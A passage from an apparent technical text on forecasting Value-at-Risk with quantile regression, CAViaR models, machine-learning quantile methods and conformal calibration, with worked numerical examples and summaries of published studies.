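The predictors $x$ can be anything the forecaster knows the day before. The coefficients minimise the sum of the pinball losses and can be found quickly by linear programming. Each coefficient measures how much the bound changes with a predictor, which can differ greatly from how much the average loss changes.

In *Extremal Quantile Regression*, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016) applied the method to 1,738 daily returns on Citigroup shares from 2009 to 2015. Their predictors were the previous day's gains and losses in Citigroup, the Dow Jones Industrial index and an index of US financial stocks. Most coefficients were statistically insignificant, as expected if returns are hard to predict, but a fall in Citigroup's share price significantly lowered the extreme low quantiles of the next day's return.

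One day of predictors cannot capture volatility that builds up over weeks. *Conditional Quantile Estimation for GARCH Models* points out that equations using the absolute returns of earlier days need too many terms to capture the lasting influence of old shocks. GARCH solves this problem by including yesterday's variance, and quantile regression can similarly include yesterday's VaR.

### CAViaR

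Engle and Manganelli (2004) built their conditional autoregressive value at risk (CAViaR) models on this idea. They proposed four forms, which differ in how the bound reacts to yesterday's result.

In the symmetric absolute value form, the bound rises in proportion to the size of yesterday's move, whether it was a gain or a loss:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 \mathrm{VaR}_{t-1} + \beta_3 |L_{t-1}|.$$

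The asymmetric slope form has separate coefficients for gains and losses, so it can capture the tendency of stock market risk to rise more after a fall:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 \mathrm{VaR}_{t-1} + \beta_3 \max(-L_{t-1}, 0) + \beta_4 \max(L_{t-1}, 0).$$

Indirect GARCH works with squares, which makes the bound react more than proportionally to very large moves:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_t = \sqrt{\beta_1 + \beta_2 \mathrm{VaR}_{t-1}^2 + \beta_3 L_{t-1}^2}.$$

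The adaptive form reacts almost entirely to whether an exceedance occurred:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_t = \mathrm{VaR}_{t-1} + \beta_1\left\{\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(G\,[\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1} - L_{t-1}]\right)} - \alpha\right\}.$$

The fraction is a smoothed version of yesterday's hit, close to one after a clear exceedance and close to zero otherwise. Engle and Manganelli set the constant $G$, which controls the smoothing, to 10. After an exceedance the bound rises by about $\beta_1(1-\alpha)$, and on any other day it falls by about $\beta_1\alpha$. At α = 1%, it takes 99 days without an exceedance to undo one increase. Some conformal methods use a similar rule.

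Engle and Manganelli fitted all four forms to 2,892 daily returns on the S&P 500 from 1986 onwards. For 99% VaR, their symmetric coefficients were 0.204, 0.873 and 0.382. If yesterday's VaR was 2.5% and the index lost 3%, today's VaR is

$$0.204 + 0.873 \times 2.5 + 0.382 \times 3 = 3.53\%.$$

If the index then loses only 0.5%, tomorrow's VaR is 3.48%, so the effect of the large loss fades slowly. The table gives today's VaR under each fitted form, starting from the same 2.5%.

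| Form | After a 3% loss | After a 10% loss | After a 3% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric absolute value | 3.53% | 6.21% | 3.53% |
| Asymmetric slope | 3.82% | 7.30% | 2.29% |
| Indirect GARCH | 3.87% | 10.55% | 3.87% |
| Adaptive | 3.05% | 3.05% | 2.49% |

The adaptive bound rises no further after a 10% loss than after a 3% loss, which is a serious drawback in a crash. *Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers* (2026) says the symmetric form's main limitation is that it treats gains and losses equally. Forecasters can also replace the return with a better measure of the day's volatility. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) includes versions that use the day's price range or its realised volatility, which is computed from prices within the day.

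Fitting a CAViaR model is harder than fitting a linear quantile regression, because each day's VaR depends on all the earlier VaRs, which depend on the same coefficients. An optimiser can easily stop at a poor solution. Engle and Manganelli tried at least 10,000 random sets of starting coefficients for each model, kept the best 5 to 15, and ran two optimisation routines in turn from each.

### Which assumptions change

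If the expected loss is zero, a GARCH forecast of VaR is $q\sigma_t$, where $q$ is the quantile of the standardised surprises. Multiplying the GARCH(1,1) equation by $q^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{VaR}_t^2 = q^2\omega + q^2 a\,L_{t-1}^2 + b\,\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1}^2,$$

which is the indirect GARCH form. The forecaster no longer has to choose an error distribution, because the fitted coefficients already contain $q$. The symmetric and asymmetric forms correspond in the same way to models in which the standard deviation, not the variance, follows a GARCH-type equation.

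CAViaR models also cover cases that GARCH rules out. Under GARCH, the surprises always follow the same distribution, so the 95% and 99% bounds both move in proportion to volatility. Fitting a separate CAViaR equation at each level lets the far tail move differently from the rest of the distribution, for instance when volatility is constant but extreme losses become more common. Engle and Manganelli found that different CAViaR forms did best at 95% and 99%, and took this as evidence against the GARCH assumption. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from only three return series and one test period.

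But the forecaster has to correctly specify how the quantile changes over time. If risk rises only after losses, a symmetric equation can still produce exceedances on 1% of days, but too many of them will follow losses and too few will follow gains. The dynamic quantile test, which Engle and Manganelli introduced in the same paper, can detect such patterns. GARCH makes better use of the data when its assumptions are roughly right, because every day's return helps to estimate volatility, while the estimate of a 99% quantile depends mostly on the few losses near or beyond it.

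### Machine-learning versions

The pinball loss can train more flexible models than a linear equation. In a neural network, training adjusts the weights to reduce the average pinball loss. *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* (2025) describes how one network can predict several quantile levels at once. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the slope of the loss at the current forecast. For the pinball loss, that slope takes only two values, one for exceedances and one for other days, so the algorithm builds each new tree by searching for conditions under which the current bound fails too often or too rarely.

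A quantile regression forest is closer to historical simulation. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest*, set out the steps:

1. Grow many decision trees, each on a random resample of the data and with some randomness in how it splits them.
2. Send today's predictors down each tree to a final group, called a leaf, and divide a weight of one equally among the past observations in that leaf.
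3. Average the weights over all the trees.
4. Sort the past losses and take the smallest one at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α.

The result is a historical simulation that gives more weight to observations made under conditions like today's. Like ordinary historical simulation, it cannot forecast a VaR above the largest loss in the data. If 50 observations have equal weight and the rest have none, the 99% VaR is the largest of those 50 losses.

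These methods are most useful when there are many predictors. For example, a fall in share prices may matter more when credit is tight. A linear equation captures this only if the forecaster adds a term combining the two, but trees and networks can fit it without one. Wang and colleagues chose a forest because large portfolios depend on many risk factors, and options make the losses highly nonlinear in those factors. But they train the forest on simulated losses, so they can generate as many extreme outcomes as their computers allow, while a forecaster who trains on real daily losses has only the extremes that occurred.

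*A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) instead uses machine learning only to forecast volatility and obtains VaR by filtered historical simulation, so the flexible model learns from every day's data rather than mainly from the tail.

### Too few losses in the tail

Chernozhukov and colleagues measure the shortage of data by the expected number of exceedances per coefficient, $\alpha n/d$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $d$ here counts the coefficients including the constant. The normal approximation for standard errors is safe when this ratio is above about 30, or 15 to 20 if the predictors are continuous. When the ratio is below 1, the estimates themselves can be very inaccurate. The Citigroup regression has seven coefficients, so its ratio at α = 1% is only 2.5. Reaching 15 would take 10,500 trading days, or about 42 years.

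Coefficients for extreme quantiles can be hard to estimate reliably. At α = 0.5%, the Citigroup regression implies that a fall in the financial index makes the next day's extreme losses worse. When Chernozhukov and colleagues instead extrapolated from the 5% quantile with a Pareto-type tail, the coefficient had the opposite sign. CAViaR has fewer coefficients, but they can also be imprecise. In the symmetric model for the S&P 500, the coefficient on yesterday's move is 0.38 with a standard error of 0.28, even with more than 11 years of data. Unreliable estimates typically show up as coefficients with implausible signs and a bound that shifts noticeably when one large loss enters or leaves the sample.

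One remedy is to use regression for a less extreme quantile and extreme value theory for the tail beyond it. Trucíos and Taylor (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall of Cryptocurrencies*, fitted a CAViaR model at α = 7.5%, divided each loss by the resulting 92.5% VaR, and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the ratios above one. The more extreme VaR is then a fixed multiple of the 92.5% VaR. This brings back part of the GARCH assumption, because extreme quantiles again move in proportion to less extreme ones.

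Machine-learning versions can let the shape of the tail vary with the predictors. *Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) uses the weights from a quantile forest to fit a separate Pareto tail for each set of predictor values. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) estimates an intermediate quantile first, preferably with a forest, then uses boosting to model the excesses above it. Like any Pareto fit, both can forecast beyond the largest loss in the data.

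### Quantiles that cross

A 99% VaR can never be lower than the 97.5% VaR for the same day, but separately fitted equations can produce forecasts where it is. Suppose $x$ is the size of yesterday's move in percent, and the fitted bounds are $1.2 + 0.6x$ at 97.5% and $1.8 + 0.4x$ at 99%. The lines cross at $x = 3$. After a 5% move, the 97.5% VaR is 4.2% and the 99% VaR is 3.8%. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, often at extreme values of the predictors, where the forecast matters most. GARCH bounds cannot cross, because they multiply the same volatility by a larger $q$ at the higher confidence level.

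Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, attribute crossing to estimation error, an equation of the wrong form, or both. To fix it, they estimate many quantile levels and sort the results for each day, and they prove that the sorted curve is closer to the true one. In the example, sorting swaps the two numbers, which removes the contradiction, but both bounds may still be wrong if the equation is wrong.

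A forecaster can also prevent crossing from the start. *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (2026) uses CAViaR equations for a low and a high quantile that share every coefficient except the constant, and restricts the coefficients to keep the two quantiles in order both in and out of sample. The two quantiles then can't have different dynamics, and allowing them to differ was one of the reasons for leaving GARCH.

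### Good fit, poor coverage

Minimising the pinball loss pushes the share of exceedances in the training data towards α, even if the model is poor. For the S&P 500, losses exceeded the symmetric CAViaR model's 1% VaR on 1.00% of the days used to fit the model and on 1.8% of the next 500 days. The nine exceedances in the test period, where five were expected, could be due to chance, and Engle and Manganelli point to a burst of volatility in that period. With many predictors, however, the forecasts are systematically biased towards too many exceedances.

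Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for independent data in which the linear equation is exactly right. With $d$ predictors and $n$ observations, and $d/n$ small, the chance of an exceedance on new data is roughly

$$\alpha + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha\right)\frac{d}{n}.$$

With 20 predictors and 1,000 observations, losses would exceed a 95% bound on 5.9% of days and a 99% bound on about 2%. The 99% figure is only a rough guide, because the sample has fewer expected exceedances than predictors, but an extra percentage point matters far more at 99%, where the target is only 1%. The bias occurs because errors in the coefficients make the bound too high on some days and too low on others. Losses just below the true quantile are more common than losses just above it, so lowering the bound adds more exceedances than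 raising it by the same amount removes.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated 90% bounds with 300 observations. The coverage bias was visible with 15 or 30 predictors, and with 90 predictors the error rate was more than double the intended 10%. Heavy tails may harm calibration less than extra predictors do. Bogani, Fontana and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Quantile Prediction for Growth-at-Risk*, found that linear quantile regression was satisfactorily calibrated in simulated time series even when the errors had no finite variance, but that adding many predictors made its calibration clearly worse.

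More flexible models can do even worse. Bai and colleagues found severe under-coverage for neural networks on real data. They also proved that in a linear model with far more coefficients than observations, training can produce a bound that passes through every training outcome. New outcomes then exceed it about half the time, whatever the intended α. The clearest sign of the problem is an exceedance rate that is right on the training data but much too high on later data.

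The classical guarantees do not rule out any of this, because they apply only as the sample grows without limit. Engle and Manganelli's proof that CAViaR estimates converge to the true coefficients assumes that the equation has the right form and that technical conditions hold which they call "impossible to verify in finite samples". The corresponding proof for Wang and colleagues' forest assumes that the number of observations in every leaf grows indefinitely.

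Gibbs and colleagues reduce the bias by estimating how often the bound covers an observation left out of the fit, then fitting at a stricter level until that rate matches the target. In their simulations, this was enough with up to one predictor for every ten observations. With more predictors per observation, they also had to shrink the coefficients towards zero. Conformal calibration can instead keep the fitted model unchanged and shift its bound by an amount calculated from its errors on held-out data.

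## Calibrating a forecast without assuming a distribution

A bank whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 2% of days could look for a better model or adjust the forecasts from its current one. To adjust them, it would measure how far recent losses were above or below the forecasts, then raise the forecasts by enough to have covered about 99% of those losses. Conformal calibration sets the size of this adjustment using a particular order statistic of the past errors. If those errors and the next one are exchangeable, the probability of an exceedance is then at most α (1% in this example), even if the original model is poor, and for any distribution of losses.

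The simplest version is split conformal calibration. It works with any base forecaster, meaning the model whose forecast it corrects:

1. Divide the past days into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ days, and fit the base forecaster on the training set alone.
2. Issue a forecast for each calibration day and compute the conformity score, which is the loss minus the forecast: $S_i = L_i - \mathrm{VaR}_i$.
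3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take $S_{(k)}$, the score with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up to a whole number.
4. Add that score to the next forecast: $\mathrm{VaR}^{\mathrm{cal}}_{n+1} = \mathrm{VaR}_{n+1} + S_{(k)}$.

With 500 calibration days and α = 1%, $k$ is 496, so the correction is the fifth largest score. If this score is 0.6% and the base forecast of tomorrow's VaR is 2.5%, the calibrated VaR is 3.1%. When the base forecasts are too high, the fifth largest score is negative and calibration lowers the VaR.

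Adding a constant to every base forecast does not change the calibrated bound, because every score falls by the same constant. The base forecaster therefore determines only how the bound moves from day to day, and calibration sets its level. If the base forecast is zero every day, the scores equal the losses and the method reduces to historical simulation.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is the ranking argument for historical simulation, applied to errors instead of losses. Treat the fitted forecaster as fixed, and suppose that the $n$ calibration scores and the next day's score $S_{n+1}$ are exchangeable and have no ties. Then $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among all the scores. The next loss exceeds the calibrated bound exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is greater than $S_{(k)}$, which means that at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it and its rank is $k+1$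 or higher. There are $n+1-k$ such ranks, so

$$\Pr\left(L_{n+1} > \mathrm{VaR}^{\mathrm{cal}}_{n+1}\right) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The inequality holds because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Rounding up adds less than one to $k$, so the chance of an exceedance is also greater than $\alpha - 1/(n+1)$. Ties can only make an exceedance less likely.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, but it does require separate training and calibration sets. If the bank also fitted the forecaster to the calibration days, the errors on those days would tend to be smaller than on a new day, and the new score would rank too high too often. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model for every possible value of the next loss. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, this makes better use of the data but takes far more computing,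 so split conformal prediction is more common in practice.

Daily losses are rarely exchangeable, however, and the proof gives only marginal coverage, so the exceedances could still all fall in turbulent months.

If the bank can sort days into a few groups in advance, it can do better by calibrating each group separately. In the earlier example of a constant bound, 100 turbulent announcement days were scattered at random among 1,000. The bank would correct its forecast for an announcement day using only the scores from such days. With 100 scores, it would use the largest, and the chance of an exceedance on the next announcement day would be 1/101, or 0.99%. For the other 900 days, it would use the ninth largest, and the chance would be 9/901. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this method gives the intended coverage within every group, but each group needs enough scores.

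### How many calibration days

The table shows the result of the ranking rule for 99% VaR. The last column assumes that the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

| Calibration days | Score the rule picks | Average chance of an exceedance | Standard deviation of the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | None (infinite bound) | 0% | 0 points |
| 99 | Largest | 1.00% | 0.99 points |
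| 250 | 2nd largest | 0.80% | 0.56 points |
| 500 | 5th largest | 1.00% | 0.44 points |
| 1,000 | 10th largest | 1.00% | 0.31 points |
| 5,000 | 50th largest | 1.00% | 0.14 points |

With 250 days, $251 \times 0.99 = 248.49$, which rounds up to 249, the rank of the second largest score. The rounding makes this bound slightly too conservative. Using the third largest, as Pritsker did for historical simulation, would give a 3/251, or 1.2%, chance of exceedance.

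With 99 days, the bound is the largest score. With 98, $99 \times 0.99 = 98.01$ rounds up to 99, and there is no 99th score, so the bound is infinite and therefore useless. Using the largest of the 98 scores instead would not be safe, because a new score has a 1-in-99 chance of exceeding it, which is just above the 1% allowed.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, but the bank has only one and may use it for months. If the fifth largest score in that set happens to be low, the chance of an exceedance is above 1% on every day the bank uses it. The coverage for a particular calibration set is called training-conditional coverage.

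For independent scores, its distribution has a simple form. Let $F$ be the distribution function of the scores. The true coverage with a given calibration set is $F(S_{(k)})$. Each $F(S_i)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the coverage is distributed like the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform draws, which follows a Beta$(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution. With 500 days, the chance of an exceedance therefore follows a Beta(5, 496) distribution. Its mean is 0.998% and its standard deviation is

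$$\sqrt{\frac{5 \times 496}{501^2 \times 502}} = 0.44\%.$$

About 90% of calibration sets give a true exceedance probability between 0.4% and 1.8%, and 13% of all sets give one above 1.5%. So even when every assumption holds, about one bank in eight would have at least 50% more exceedances than intended in the long run.

A bank can protect itself against an unlucky calibration set by setting its threshold at a higher score. To be at least 90% sure that the true chance of an exceedance is no more than 1%, it must use the second largest of 500 scores, because the third largest gives only 88% confidence. The average exceedance chance is then 0.4%, so the bank will usually hold more capital than it needs. With 5,000 scores, the 41st largest is enough and the average is 0.82%, but collecting that many daily scores takes about 20 years. Angelopoulos and colleagues also stress that these results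 require independent draws from one distribution, and that exchangeability alone is not enough.

### Choosing the score

The guarantee holds for any score the bank fixes in advance, but the score determines which days get a large correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. If the score is the loss minus the forecast, the correction shifts every forecast by the same number of percentage points, which works badly if the base forecaster's errors grow with volatility.

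The earlier portfolio has a standard deviation of 1% on 900 calm days and 3% on 100 turbulent ones. If the base forecast is always 30% too low, losses exceed it on 5.2% of days. Adding about 0.79 percentage points to every forecast brings the overall rate to 1%, as intended. But the base forecast was too low by 0.70 points on calm days and 2.09 on turbulent ones, so the chance of an exceedance is now 0.8% on a calm day and 2.9% on a turbulent one.

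The alternative is to divide each score by the day's volatility forecast and multiply the correction by tomorrow's:

$$S_i = \frac{L_i - \mathrm{VaR}_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \mathrm{VaR}^{\mathrm{cal}}_{n+1} = \mathrm{VaR}_{n+1} + \sigma_{n+1} S_{(k)}.$$

In the example this gives 1% on both kinds of day. When the base forecaster is a GARCH model with $\mathrm{VaR}_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t q$, the scaled score is the standardised residual minus $q$. The calibrated bound is then $\mu_{n+1} + \sigma_{n+1} z_{(k)}$, where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest standardised residual, so it does not depend on the assumed quantile $q$. This is filtered historical simulation, with residuals from held-out days and a slightly more careful choice of rank. The ranking argument suits scaled scores better than additive ones, which still cluster along with volatility.

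A third option, conformalised quantile regression, leaves the adaptation to the base forecaster. In its original two-sided form, the bank estimates a low quantile $\hat q_{\mathrm{lo}}$ and a high quantile $\hat q_{\mathrm{hi}}$ of the loss, and the score is

$$S_i = \max\left\{\hat q_{\mathrm{lo},i} - L_i,\; L_i - \hat q_{\mathrm{hi},i}\right\}.$$

The score is positive when the loss falls outside the interval and negative when it falls inside. Moving both ends outwards by $S_{(k)}$ gives the calibrated interval. VaR uses only the high quantile, so the score is again loss minus forecast. The quantile regression already sets a higher bound on dangerous days, so a constant shift may be enough. The shift removes the average under-coverage that comes from fitting many predictors, but it can't correct coefficients that put the high bounds on the wrong days.

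Some versions of the one-sided score replace negative values with zero, so the correction can never be negative. This is a mistake if the base forecast may be too high. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) compared the truncated score with the signed score, which keeps negative values, on simulated skewed data. On the side where the base forecast was too cautious, the truncated score left coverage at 100% when the target was 95%. The signed score reduced coverage to 96.9% and made the average interval 18% narrower.

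### How far to trust a volatility measure

Scaling assumes that the volatility forecast is good. If it reacts too slowly to a crisis, the correction will be too small just when the bank needs it. Zhong (2026), in *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk*, studied how closely the correction should follow an imperfect volatility measure $v_t$. Zhong's correction has the form

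$$\mathrm{VaR}^{\mathrm{cal}}_t = \mathrm{VaR}_t + c\, v_t^{\rho}, \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1,$$

where $c$ is an order statistic of the scores $(L_i - \mathrm{VaR}_i)/v_i^{\rho}$. Setting ρ = 0 gives the additive correction, and ρ = 1 the fully scaled one. If volatility triples, the correction stays the same at ρ = 0, grows by a factor of 1.7 at ρ = 0.5, and triples at ρ = 1.

Suppose the measure is right on calibration days but shows only 40% of the actual volatility when the forecast is made in a crisis. The correction is then 60% too small at ρ = 1, 37% too small at ρ = 0.5, and unaffected at ρ = 0. If the measure were wrong by the same factor every day, $c$ would adjust to cancel the error.

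Zhong tested the idea by making 1,730 daily forecasts of 95% VaR for each of six exchange-traded funds, which held US and emerging-market shares, gold and Treasury bonds. The volatility measure was the average of recent volatility, a GARCH-type estimate and the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices. Zhong counted a day as stressed when the VIX was unusually high and the fund had fallen well below its recent peak. The table gives the share of stressed days on which losses exceeded the bound, against a target of 5%. For the last column, Zhong cut the volatility measure on stressed days to 40% of its value.

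| Base forecaster | No correction | Additive (ρ = 0) | Fully scaled (ρ = 1) | Fully scaled, measure too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 17.2% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| Linear quantile regression | 22.1% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Empirical quantile scaled by GARCH-type volatility | 6.1% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 4.7% |

For the first two forecasters, full scaling worked better than the additive correction when the volatility measure was good and worse when the measure was too low. The third forecaster already accounted for volatility and needed little correction. Averages over all days hid most of this. Before correction, historical simulation had an exceedance rate of 6.0% overall but 17.2% under stress.

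However, these gains from calibration are probably overstated. Zhong fitted each base forecaster on 504 days and reserved the next 378 for choosing ρ and calibrating. Historical simulation therefore used losses at least a year and a half old, while the correction used the latest 126 days. Some of the improvement must come from the more recent data, which an ordinary historical simulation would also have used. The six funds also had only about 1,000 stressed observations in total, many on the same dates, so differences of a percentage point or two are uncertain.

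Calibration helped a strong forecaster less. Zhong applied it to an asymmetric slope CAViaR model, using a separate sample for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Full scaling cut the model's exceedance rate from 5.9% to 5.5% overall and from 7.3% to 5.4% under stress, where the difference was about four exceedances. The average pinball loss rose by 3%, so the forecasts got slightly worse by that measure.

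### Why VaR needs a one-sided score

Much conformal software produces two-sided intervals. A 90% interval guarantees only that misses on the two sides add up to at most 10%. The proof doesn't guarantee an equal split, so all the misses could fall on the loss side, and the loss end of the interval is guaranteed only 90% coverage. Cuonzo and Deliu point out that Fantazzini's study of crypto-assets used this end as a 95% VaR, with two-sided conformalised quantile regression. Similarly, the loss end of a 98% interval is guaranteed only 98% coverage, when a bank would want 99%.

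This gap in the proof matters in practice when the distribution is skewed. Suppose the score is the absolute distance between the loss and a central forecast. If large losses are more common than equally large gains, most of the largest scores come from losses. The order statistic sets the same distance on both sides, so it is too short for losses and too long for gains.

Cuonzo and Deliu simulated this with 500 series of 3,000 independent returns from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. They compared ordinary two-sided 90% intervals with intervals made from two separate one-sided bounds, each aiming for 95%. (In returns, losses are in the lower tail.)

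| Score | Lower-tail coverage, two-sided | Lower-tail coverage, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean forecast | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Distance scaled by volatility | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Quantile (signed in the one-sided version) | 91.1% | 95.4% |

The two-sided intervals had the right coverage overall, but almost all the returns outside them were losses. Using their lower end as a 95% VaR would have produced nearly twice the intended number of exceedances. With symmetric distributions, the two approaches performed almost identically. The simulation somewhat disadvantages the quantile score, because the score started from symmetric base quantiles, produced by a model with normal errors. Base quantiles from a quantile regression that captured the skewness would have needed less correction.

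Calibrating the two bounds separately made the intervals wider, by about 15% for the simplest score. The extra width matters to an investor who wants a range for the return, but a bank that needs only VaR can calibrate just the loss side.

Cuonzo and Deliu also tried both approaches on three exchange-traded funds, starting from GARCH forecasts with Student-t errors. One fund tracked the S&P 500 from 2018 to 2025. The data for the other two, a leveraged technology fund and an energy fund, ran from 2019 to 2021 and included the Covid crash. The target was a 10% chance of a return below the bound. In all three funds, returns fell below the plain GARCH bound and the two-sided bound too often, and the one-sided bounds came closest to the target. This fits the simulations, but a 10% tail is much easier to calibrate than a 1% tail. The fund forecasts also used a feedback method, which adjusts the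 bound after each return according to whether the return fell below it, so these results do not test the split conformal proof.

### Extreme levels

The bound is infinite whenever α is below $1/(n+1)$. A finite 99.9% VaR therefore needs at least 999 calibration days, about four years, and a 99.99% VaR needs almost 40 years. With only just enough data, the bound depends on the single largest score.

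Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, replace the order statistic with an estimate from extreme value theory. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above a high threshold and use the same quantile formula as McNeil and Frey, with the errors of any forecaster in place of GARCH residuals. Suppose a bank is calibrating a 99.9% VaR. The threshold is likely to be negative, because losses stay well below such a high bound on nearly every day. If 5% of the scores lie above a threshold of −1.5%, and the fit has shape 0.2 and scale 0.4%, the correction in percentage points is

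$$-1.5 + \frac{0.4}{0.2}\left[\left(\frac{0.05}{0.001}\right)^{0.2} - 1\right] = 0.87.$$

The estimate could easily be too low, because it extrapolates from few observations. Pasche and colleagues therefore recommend using the upper end $U$ of a confidence interval for a score quantile. They pick two small probabilities that satisfy

$$(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and compute a confidence interval with coverage $1-\alpha_2$ for the $(1-\alpha_1)$ quantile. The reasoning takes two steps. With probability at least $1-\alpha_2$, $U$ is at or above the true quantile. When it is, a new independent score stays below $U$ with probability at least $1-\alpha_1$. Multiplying the two gives at least $1-\alpha$.

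For 99.9% VaR, the natural choice is to make both probabilities about 0.05%. In the example, moving from the 99.9% to the 99.95% quantile raises the correction from 0.87 to 1.52 points. The upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval around that quantile would be higher still, so this protection requires a large correction.

Pasche and colleagues prefer to compute the interval with the profile likelihood. For each candidate value of the quantile, the method finds the best-fitting Pareto distribution with that quantile, and it keeps the candidates whose fit is not much worse than the best overall. The interval can extend further above the estimate than below it, which suits heavy tails, where low values of the quantile are easier to rule out than high ones.

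Simulations tested the method with heavy-tailed errors, 1,000 to 10,000 calibration observations, and α from 0.1% down to 0.001%. Ordinary conformal bounds were infinite in most cases. The simple Pareto estimate often gave too little coverage when the calibration set was small. The profile-likelihood bound's average coverage reached the target in every setting when the base forecasts were the true quantiles, and fell slightly short in one setting when the base was a neural network. With a badly misspecified linear model as the base, average coverage was at or above the target, but the bound would have been too high in some conditions and too low in others.

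With 1,000 observations and α = 0.001%, the profile-likelihood calculation failed in up to 85% of runs. The failure rate was at most 2% with 3,163 observations, and zero with 10,000. When the calculation fails, Pasche and colleagues suggest changing the threshold slightly or using an interval from resampled data instead. The bounds were also too cautious at the less extreme levels, and more so when the errors were normal.

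In their real-data example, they forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern. They trained several models on data from before the calibration period, calibrated them on ten years of daily data and tested them on the next 38 years. They gave more weight to scores from the same time of year to allow for the seasons. At the 99.9% level and above, the original forecasts mostly had too many exceedances, and ordinary conformal calibration gave infinite bounds at the two highest levels. The Pareto version met its target at every level above 95% for all the models. But at 99.99%, a correct bound would be exceeded only 1.4 times in 38 years on average, and about a quarter of the time it would not be exceeded at all. The test at that level can therefore barely distinguish a correct bound from one that is far too high.

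With a finite bound, the forecast no longer has the original guarantee, which held for any distribution and every sample size. The product rule is exact, but it needs a confidence interval with correct coverage. The Pareto-based interval's coverage is only approximately correct, and only in large samples and above a high enough threshold. Pasche and colleagues note that no method can avoid this loss beyond the range of the data.

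### Calibrating on simulated losses

Simulated losses are exchangeable by construction and provide almost unlimited calibration data. Banks with large option portfolios often simulate losses because revaluing the whole portfolio takes too long during the trading day. Wang and colleagues train a quantile regression forest on such simulations to estimate VaR, then add a conformal step to correct the estimates.

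Overnight, the bank simulates many independent market paths. Each path pairs the risk factors at the time of the forecast with the portfolio's loss at the end of the risk horizon. The bank trains the forest on 70% of the pairs and uses the remaining 30% to compute the correction from loss minus forecast. During the day, it enters the observed prices into the forest and adds the correction to the resulting forecast, which takes very little time. The simulated pairs are independent draws from one distribution, so the ranking proof applies in full to a new draw from the simulator.

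Wang and colleagues tested this on a portfolio of 20 call options on four shares, forecasting the loss at one week from the prices after one day. To measure coverage, they simulated 25,000 losses at each set of prices they checked. Before calibration, the forest's VaR was too low at all four levels from 90% to 99.5%. Its coverage improved with more training data but stayed clearly below the target. After calibration, average coverage reached the target at each level.

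However, calibration reduced the typical distance between the forecasts and the true VaR only at the 99.5% level. Adding one number to every forecast corrects the average exceedance rate, but it leaves the forest's bound too high for some prices and too low for others. Wang and colleagues prove that this unevenness fades as the number of simulations grows, under conditions on the forest and the loss distribution. For any fixed number of simulations, the guarantee holds only on average over possible prices.

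Their correction uses the ordinary empirical quantile, without the $n+1$ in the rank. With 500 calibration scores and a 99% target, it would pick the sixth largest score and give a 1.2% chance of exceedance. In large simulations, both this difference and the random variation from the calibration set almost vanish. With 100,000 scores, the standard deviation of the true exceedance chance is 0.03 percentage points.

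The simulator may still be wrong. In the experiment, share prices followed geometric Brownian motion, a standard model with constant volatility and no sudden jumps, and each share had an annual volatility of 15%. If actual volatility were 30%, losses could exceed the bound far more often than intended, and running more simulations would not reveal the problem. The bank could detect it only by comparing its forecasts with real losses.

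## Keeping coverage when losses are dependent and markets change

A calibration set from calm months is a poor guide to losses in a crisis. Suppose a bank calibrates a constant VaR on 500 days of normally distributed losses with a volatility of 1%. Its 99% VaR is then about 2.33%. If volatility jumps to 3%, losses exceed that bound on 22% of days, or about once a week. The ranking proof no longer applies, because the next score tends to be larger than the scores in the calibration set. A rolling calibration set adjusts slowly, like historical simulation. A base forecaster that follows volatility reduces the problem, but its errors also grow when it reacts late.

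Conformal methods with feedback raise the bound after each exceedance and lower it after each day without one. Weighted conformal methods give recent days, or days similar to the one being forecast, more influence on the correction.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the feedback method on which many later ones build. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps the ranking rule of split conformal calibration but replaces α with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes every day:

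$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - I_t).$$

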